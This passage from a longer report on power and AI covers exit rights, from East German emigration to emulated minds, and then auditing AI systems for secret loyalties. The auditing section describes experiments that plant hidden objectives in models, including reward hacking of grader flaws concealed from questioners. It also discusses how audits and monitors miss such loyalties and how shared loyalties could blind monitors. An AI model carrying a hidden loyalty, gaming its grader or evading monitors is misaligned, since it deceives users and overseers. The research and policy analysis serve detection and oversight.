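Unlike a telephone company, East Germany could use force to keep people from leaving. About 2.7 million people left for West Germany between 1949 and 1961, or roughly 211,000 a year, according to the West German figures in German History in Documents and Images' *East-West German Immigration Statistics (1962–1990)*. After the government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, the number fell by 90%, to an average of about 21,000 a year from 1962 to 1988.

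Figures in the same archive's *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* imply that about two-thirds of those later emigrants had permission to leave. They were mostly of retirement age, according to its *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*. The number who escaped through the border fortifications fell from 5,761 in 1962 to 160 in 1985. The East German government was therefore keeping workers it needed and releasing many people whose work it didn't need. It also released political prisoners in return for payment from West Germany, 2,669 of them in 1985 alone.

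East Germany lost about a seventh of its population to the early departures, so its rulers closed the border. In the 1980s they used emigration to get rid of critics, and legal departures rose from 7,729 in 1983 to 34,982 in 1984. Both decisions fit Hirschman's original view that exit (leaving) can weaken voice (protest).

Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, argues that exit and voice reinforced each other in 1989, when mass flight and growing demonstrations together brought down the East German regime. Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving East Germans a way out that their own government didn't control, and almost 344,000 people reached West Germany that year. Some marchers in Leipzig shouted that they wanted to leave. Others shouted that they were staying, which activists later told Hirschman also meant "you won't get rid of us".

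A host has most reason to withdraw an exit right once departures begin to harm it. Someone else must therefore be able to keep the way out open, as Hungary did for East Germans. Most people who want to leave a dictatorship also lack the kind of destination East Germans had, a richer country that shared their language and treated them as citizens.

### What a digital mind would need in order to leave

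Ruth couldn't cross a border on her own. The company, or someone with power over it, would have to move her, and the move would have to meet several conditions.

| What Ruth would need | Nearest existing law or technique | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy of her state | GDPR exports; backups of whole computers | A legal right to the whole state of a mind, and a way to check that nothing is absent |
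| Proof that nobody altered it | Cryptographic fingerprints | An independent record of every legitimate change |
| A compatible host | European rules on switching cloud providers | A common format for emulations, and a host obliged to accept her |
| Means to pay for running | Ordinary property law, for humans | A right for digital minds to own money |
| Deletion or freeing of the old copy | The GDPR's right to erasure; encryption | Proof that the company has kept no copy |

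No country recognises software as a legal person, so Ruth would have none of these rights today. The European Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor. But the customer would be whoever paid for the hosting, which in Ruth's case might be the company holding her.

Proving that Ruth is unaltered would be especially difficult. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file into a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. If Ruth's solicitor held yesterday's hash, a new host could use it to check that it had received yesterday's Ruth intact. However, Ruth changes whenever she thinks, so today's hash would differ even if the company had not tampered with her. The new host could start from yesterday's copy, feed it a record of every input Ruth has received since then, and check whether the copy ends up in the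 same state as the Ruth the company delivered.

This test works only if the emulation always responds identically to the same inputs and the record includes all of them, even random numbers. It also requires someone to run a second Ruth through the same day. And it wouldn't show whether the company had withheld a letter from her daughter, since a letter that never arrived would not be in the record.

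No general technique can prove deletion. A small device can show that it has erased its memory by filling all of it with new random data from a checker and sending that data back. The checker must know how much memory the device has and stop it from passing anything to another machine. This is nearly impossible in a data centre. A trustee could instead encrypt Ruth's stored copies and destroy the key when she leaves, but the company might have made a readable copy while she was running, unless protected hardware prevented it.

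The order of the steps matters too. If the company deletes the old copy first and the transfer fails, Ruth is dead. If it leaves the old copy running, there are two women who both asked to leave. The safest method is probably to pause the old copy, check and start the new one, and only then delete the old one without waking it. People who think that deleting a paused copy still kills someone would want the new host to take in both copies.

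Ruth would also have to pay for the transfer, and if her wages barely covered her rent, as Shulman expects, she could save almost nothing. Suppose a checked transfer costs $1,000 and Ruth has 10 cents left from each hour's pay after rent. Working without a break, she would need 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, to save enough. Her host could keep her there by raising her rent by 10 cents an hour. A law could prevent this by making every host set aside the cost of one transfer before it starts a mind.

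Finally, Ruth has to be able to ask to leave. An outside official could question her regularly over a connection the company can't read or alter, so that she wouldn't depend on the company to pass on her request. Even then, the company could have edited her so that she no longer wanted to leave, whereas East Germany couldn't edit its citizens and needed a wall to keep them in.

### Partial dependence

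People can depend on a supplier long before they run as software. More than 350 people had received the Argus II, an implant that restores a crude form of sight, before its maker, Second Sight, stopped supporting it around 2020. If their device broke, they might have no way to repair it. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. The manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013, and she had to have the implant removed even though she and her husband had offered to buy it.

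These patients could not simply take their data to a competitor, even though neither company was trying to control anyone. A replacement might require surgery, and no other company made a compatible device. A useful exit right for implants would include spare parts, published technical details and money set aside for maintenance if the manufacturer failed.

An assistant that holds a person's memories is easier to replace, at least in principle, because she can keep a second copy of her diary in an ordinary format. The copy would also let her check whether the assistant is quoting the diary fairly. She would lose more by switching if the assistant had organised her memories in ways that only its own model could use.

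### Rights over the contents of a mind

Because a host might change a mind's wish to leave, some lawyers and neuroscientists want direct protections for the mind, which they call *neurorights*. In 2021, Chile became the first country to put one in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and information derived from it.

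Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, tested this protection in court. He had bought a headset, made by the American company Emotiv, that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he couldn't export them with his free account. The company argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used anonymised data for research. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device before allowing its sale. The court considered that research on such data needed its own specific consent.

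UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, extended these ideas in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. The recommendation calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It sets an international standard but doesn't bind governments.

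Laws that protect neural data can still leave people open to manipulation that doesn't use it. The slanted autocomplete assistants changed people's opinions without any data from their brains, so a company could obey the Chilean ruling and still run one. The EU's AI Act comes closer to a rule against manipulation. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A small shift in somebody's view of the death penalty would probably not meet that test, even if a company caused the same shift in millions of people.

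Neither kind of rule was written for emulations. An order to delete all neural data protected Girardi, but the same order would kill Ruth, because her whole mind is neural data. She would need a right to keep that data in existence and a separate right to decide who may read or change it.

### When there is nowhere to go

The calculation of the cost of leaving depends on other hosts offering better terms. If one actor controls every host, Ruth will find the same terms wherever she moves. Several owners could produce the same result by agreeing to return anyone who left. A competition authority could forbid such an agreement, but only while it had power over all the owners.

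The right to leave also does little for those who never chose their community. Nozick recognised that children would have to learn what alternatives existed, and that their home community might not want them to. A host could start a copy of Ruth, remove her memories of other hosts and never tell her that they exist. The copy would have a right to leave but wouldn't know there was anywhere to go. Regular visits from outsiders would help. Hanson's idea that copies should start life with agreed resources would also help, if those resources had to cover a move.

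People might hope to escape a world ruler by leaving Earth. *AGI and Lock-in* explains that a dominant institution might forbid this because emigrants could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. The institution could relax the ban once its own settlers held every resource within reach, but by then the emigrants would have nowhere left to settle. Distance wouldn't necessarily weaken the institution's control either. If each colony had stable values and the same preset method for settling disputes, they could all follow the original goal without contact.

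Emigrants who leave early might still be overtaken. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and a ship twice as fast could leave 20 years later and arrive first. A digital mind could make the journey by radio in just over four years, but only if somebody there had already built a receiver and was willing to run the mind.

If settlements were easy to defend, as in MacAskill's scenario, emigrants who arrived first might be safe from their old ruler. But their children and copies would live under a new ruler, and the nearest alternative would be several light years away.

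## Auditing whom an AI system serves

A right to leave protects people only if they know something is wrong. The woman with the memory aid has no reason to drop an adviser that quietly favours its maker's funds, and a general has no reason to reject robots that obey every order in training. A system is *auditable* if outsiders can check whom it serves and what it has done.

### Four questions for an auditor

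An AI system can serve the wrong party in several ways, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did people tell the model to do? | Written rules of behaviour, standing instructions, contracts for special versions | The developer, and any business that builds a product on the model |
| Does it have a secret loyalty? | The model's parameters, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code | The developer |
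| Who has used it, and for what? | Logs of requests and of computing power | The developer or host; for an army's systems, perhaps only the army |
| Is the model in use the one the auditor examined? | A digital fingerprint of the approved model, and proof of what the computers are running | The host |

If the AI adviser used by the woman with the memory aid favours its maker's funds because of a standing instruction, anyone who reads its instructions will find out. Reading them won't reveal the preference if the developer trained it into the model instead. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) reports that one widely used model regularly looked up a particular person's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. xAI displayed the model's searches, which is how users noticed in July 2025 that it was searching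 for Elon Musk's posts.

A model with no hidden loyalty can still help someone plan a coup if that person has a version without safeguards. Only a record of its use would reveal this. For Ruth, the emulated woman, such a record could show whether the company had run copies of her. But a complete record would also contain everyone's private conversations. Forethought thinks outsiders most need to know how AI is used in armies and in AI research, so an auditor could start with those uses and not read private conversations, such as one about a woman's quarrel with her brother.

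Forethought suggests taking a cryptographic hash of a model straight after training and keeping it in several safe places. A later mismatch would show that somebody had changed the model, though not how. The hash of a stored file doesn't prove that the host is running that file, and it doesn't cover instructions or filters added around the model. Apple has dealt with part of this problem in its private AI cloud by publishing the software its servers use and having its phones send data only to servers that can prove they are running it. People still have to trust the hardware that supplies the proof.

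### Finding an objective that researchers planted

Most evidence about secret loyalties comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a hidden aim and ask others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automatic grader that scores answers during training. They invented 52 flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit them, including some it had not practised on, and the researchers trained it not to admit this. Four teams who knew none of this then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model.

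Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. One failure is weak evidence, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) also found that auditors who could only question a model rarely discovered a planted loyalty, whereas a check of the training data exposed it.

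In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams, so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour, which they call a secret loyalty, was to subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigator had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with a model, and in 58% with the most helpful extra tool. Success also depended heavily on how they had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the rate was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest.

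Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which resembles loyalty to a particular party. The investigator rarely noticed this by chatting with the models, but with one tool it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

In *AuditBench*, tools for looking inside a model did worse than tools for prompting it in unusual ways. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that inspecting a model's internals is still the more promising approach, because watching behaviour alone has built-in limits. The result and the argument could both be right. The investigator in *AuditBench* often had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, which better investigators might avoid. It also had no access to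 the training data, which the successful human teams had.

A real loyalty is probably harder to find than a planted one. In the tests, the investigator knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, and nobody tampered with its evidence. The planted behaviours also appeared in fairly ordinary conversations, while a loyalty intended for a coup might affect a model's behaviour only once. Sheshadri and colleagues add that they planted the behaviours with a short burst of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually.

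Real auditors would have some advantages, though. They could spend months on one model and use a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in the experiment. A loyalty also has to benefit somebody, so auditors could list the likely beneficiaries and test for loyalty to each.

These results suggest that a clean audit should reassure people only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models have a secret loyalty and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If their method detects 58% of secret loyalties, a clean audit lowers the probability that a model has one from 5% to about 2%. If it detects 22%, the probability falls only to about 4%.

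### Making a loyalty harder to insert

Because an audit may miss a secret loyalty, Forethought also wants to make secret loyalties harder to create. It mainly proposes dividing authority inside AI companies, so that different teams control different stages of a model's development and several people review all the code. These arrangements would have to work even against the most senior executives. Forethought recommends keeping separate human teams in charge even after AI could do all the work, because a chief executive who needs several teams could be reported by any of them.

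The AI systems that help with research could provide a similar check. Forethought wants developers to train them to refuse requests to insert a secret loyalty or bypass security, and to log those requests for review. A company could test these safeguards by having some of its staff try to insert a loyalty and seeing whether anyone noticed. Armies could buy from several developers, so that one loyalty would not spread through all their systems.

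Logs help only if somebody reads them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's figures that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of internal AI activity a week. People read about 50 of those, perhaps one in a million of all records. The company therefore depends on the monitors to choose what people see. If the monitors shared a loyalty with the systems they watched, they might never flag the records that would reveal it.

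### The companies' written rules

Forethought also wants developers to publish rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar rules.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people who hold it gained it by a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

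OpenAI's Model Spec addresses seizures of power less directly. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and shaped, and rules out using its models for mass surveillance, persecution or weakening people's participation in civic life. The spec also forbids a model to pursue OpenAI's revenue as a goal of its own, which is closely relevant to secret loyalties.

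Neither company wants its models to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, but Forethought recommends setting up AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. The two positions are compatible if a company decides in advance whom a model may alert.

Each company can rewrite its own document without outside consent. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, so a specialised version for an army could follow other rules. Publication still helps, because users and journalists can compare a model's behaviour with the published text, but they can't do this for a model whose rules are secret. Forethought therefore suggests showing the full rules for military and research systems to several independent parties and publishing a redacted copy.

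### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models on terms set by the developer. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In September, after that summer's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with "employee-like access".

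Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic employees can speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The exception for customers' data could matter a great deal if a government customer were misusing a model.

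OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will receive training data, code and unfinished versions of some models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

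Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the scheme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

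The evaluators' assignments may matter more than these limits for finding secret loyalties. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developer's control. That search could miss a model that OpenAI's own leaders had made loyal to themselves, because the model would be doing what those leaders intended. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists related tasks for the other three evaluators. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest current training run, Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Any of them might find a secret loyalty, because they will see some of the right evidence, but none has the specific task of looking for one.

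### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It encourages them to adopt internal controls, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an external auditor. In the critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) points out that the auditor's reports would go to each company's own board. No public authority would receive them or impose penalties. A board could stop a disloyal engineer, but a chief executive who controlled the board could suppress the report.

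California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing staff who report such dangers. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds, so a quiet seizure of power might not qualify. Nor does it require an independent audit. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, so enforcement to date has focused on accidents.

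The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model and its source code, appoint independent experts, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The accompanying code of practice names four risks that developers should assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. None specifically covers a model that secretly serves its maker, though the Commission could pursue one as manipulation. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a secret loyalty would be most dangerous.

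| Arrangement | Main concern | Who receives the findings | Could it reveal a secret loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The public, after limited redactions | Yes, if METR looks for one |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Models that escape their developer's control | The public, after redactions | Perhaps, as a by-product |
| White House accord | Internal controls and unintended intrusions | Each company's board | Only if the company asks for such an audit |
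| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic accidents and misuse | The state, and partly the public | Mainly through an employee who reports it |
| EU AI Act | Large-scale risks from general-purpose models | The Commission | Yes, if the Commission investigates, but not in purely military systems |

### Audits of a stronger party

Dean Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for rules that cannot stop anyone strong enough to ignore them. Audits seem open to the same objection, since Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could dismiss them. 80,000 Hours considers audits for hidden loyalties fairly practical but warns that powerful people could remove such safeguards when they became inconvenient.

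If a developer's best AI is years ahead of its auditors' AI, the developer may also be able to give a system a loyalty that the auditors have no means of finding. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the same AI that the company uses for research. That helps only if the AI they receive doesn't share the loyalty, so they would also need tools from a competitor.

Forethought answers the main objection by arguing that a safeguard can work even if somebody could remove it. Expelling the auditors would warn everyone else. Many potential plotters may be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't dismantle several safeguards first. And a government can't change its contract with an AI company on its own, so removing some protections requires both parties' consent.

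Audits can also work by informing a party stronger than the company, while one still exists. According to Görgen, outside researchers at Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had accessed US government websites, which OpenAI had not noticed. The American government can act quickly, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. Neither case involved a secret loyalty, but they show that detection and intervention are both possible today.

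A warning that an AI system is secretly loyal to someone has to reach people who aren't part of the plot. If a head of government had ordered the loyalty, a confidential report to his own officials would only help him hide it better. Forethought recommends sharing such information with legislators from all the major parties, expert bodies and a significant number of the company's employees. None of this would restrain a ruler who already controlled the courts, the legislature and the army.

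Auditors may also have little time to give a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company inserts a loyalty into an AI system two years before the company becomes too powerful to stop, and that auditors inspect the system every six months with a 30% chance of finding the loyalty each time. If the inspections are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If they all use the same method and so tend to miss the same things, the chance stays close to 30%. If an intelligence explosion shortens the two years to three months, there is only a 50% chance that an inspection takes place in time, and the chance of detection falls to 15%.

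Pistillo and colleagues propose regular reports on automation, which could help officials see such a period coming. Evaluators based permanently inside a company wouldn't have to wait for the next inspection. But Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week one.
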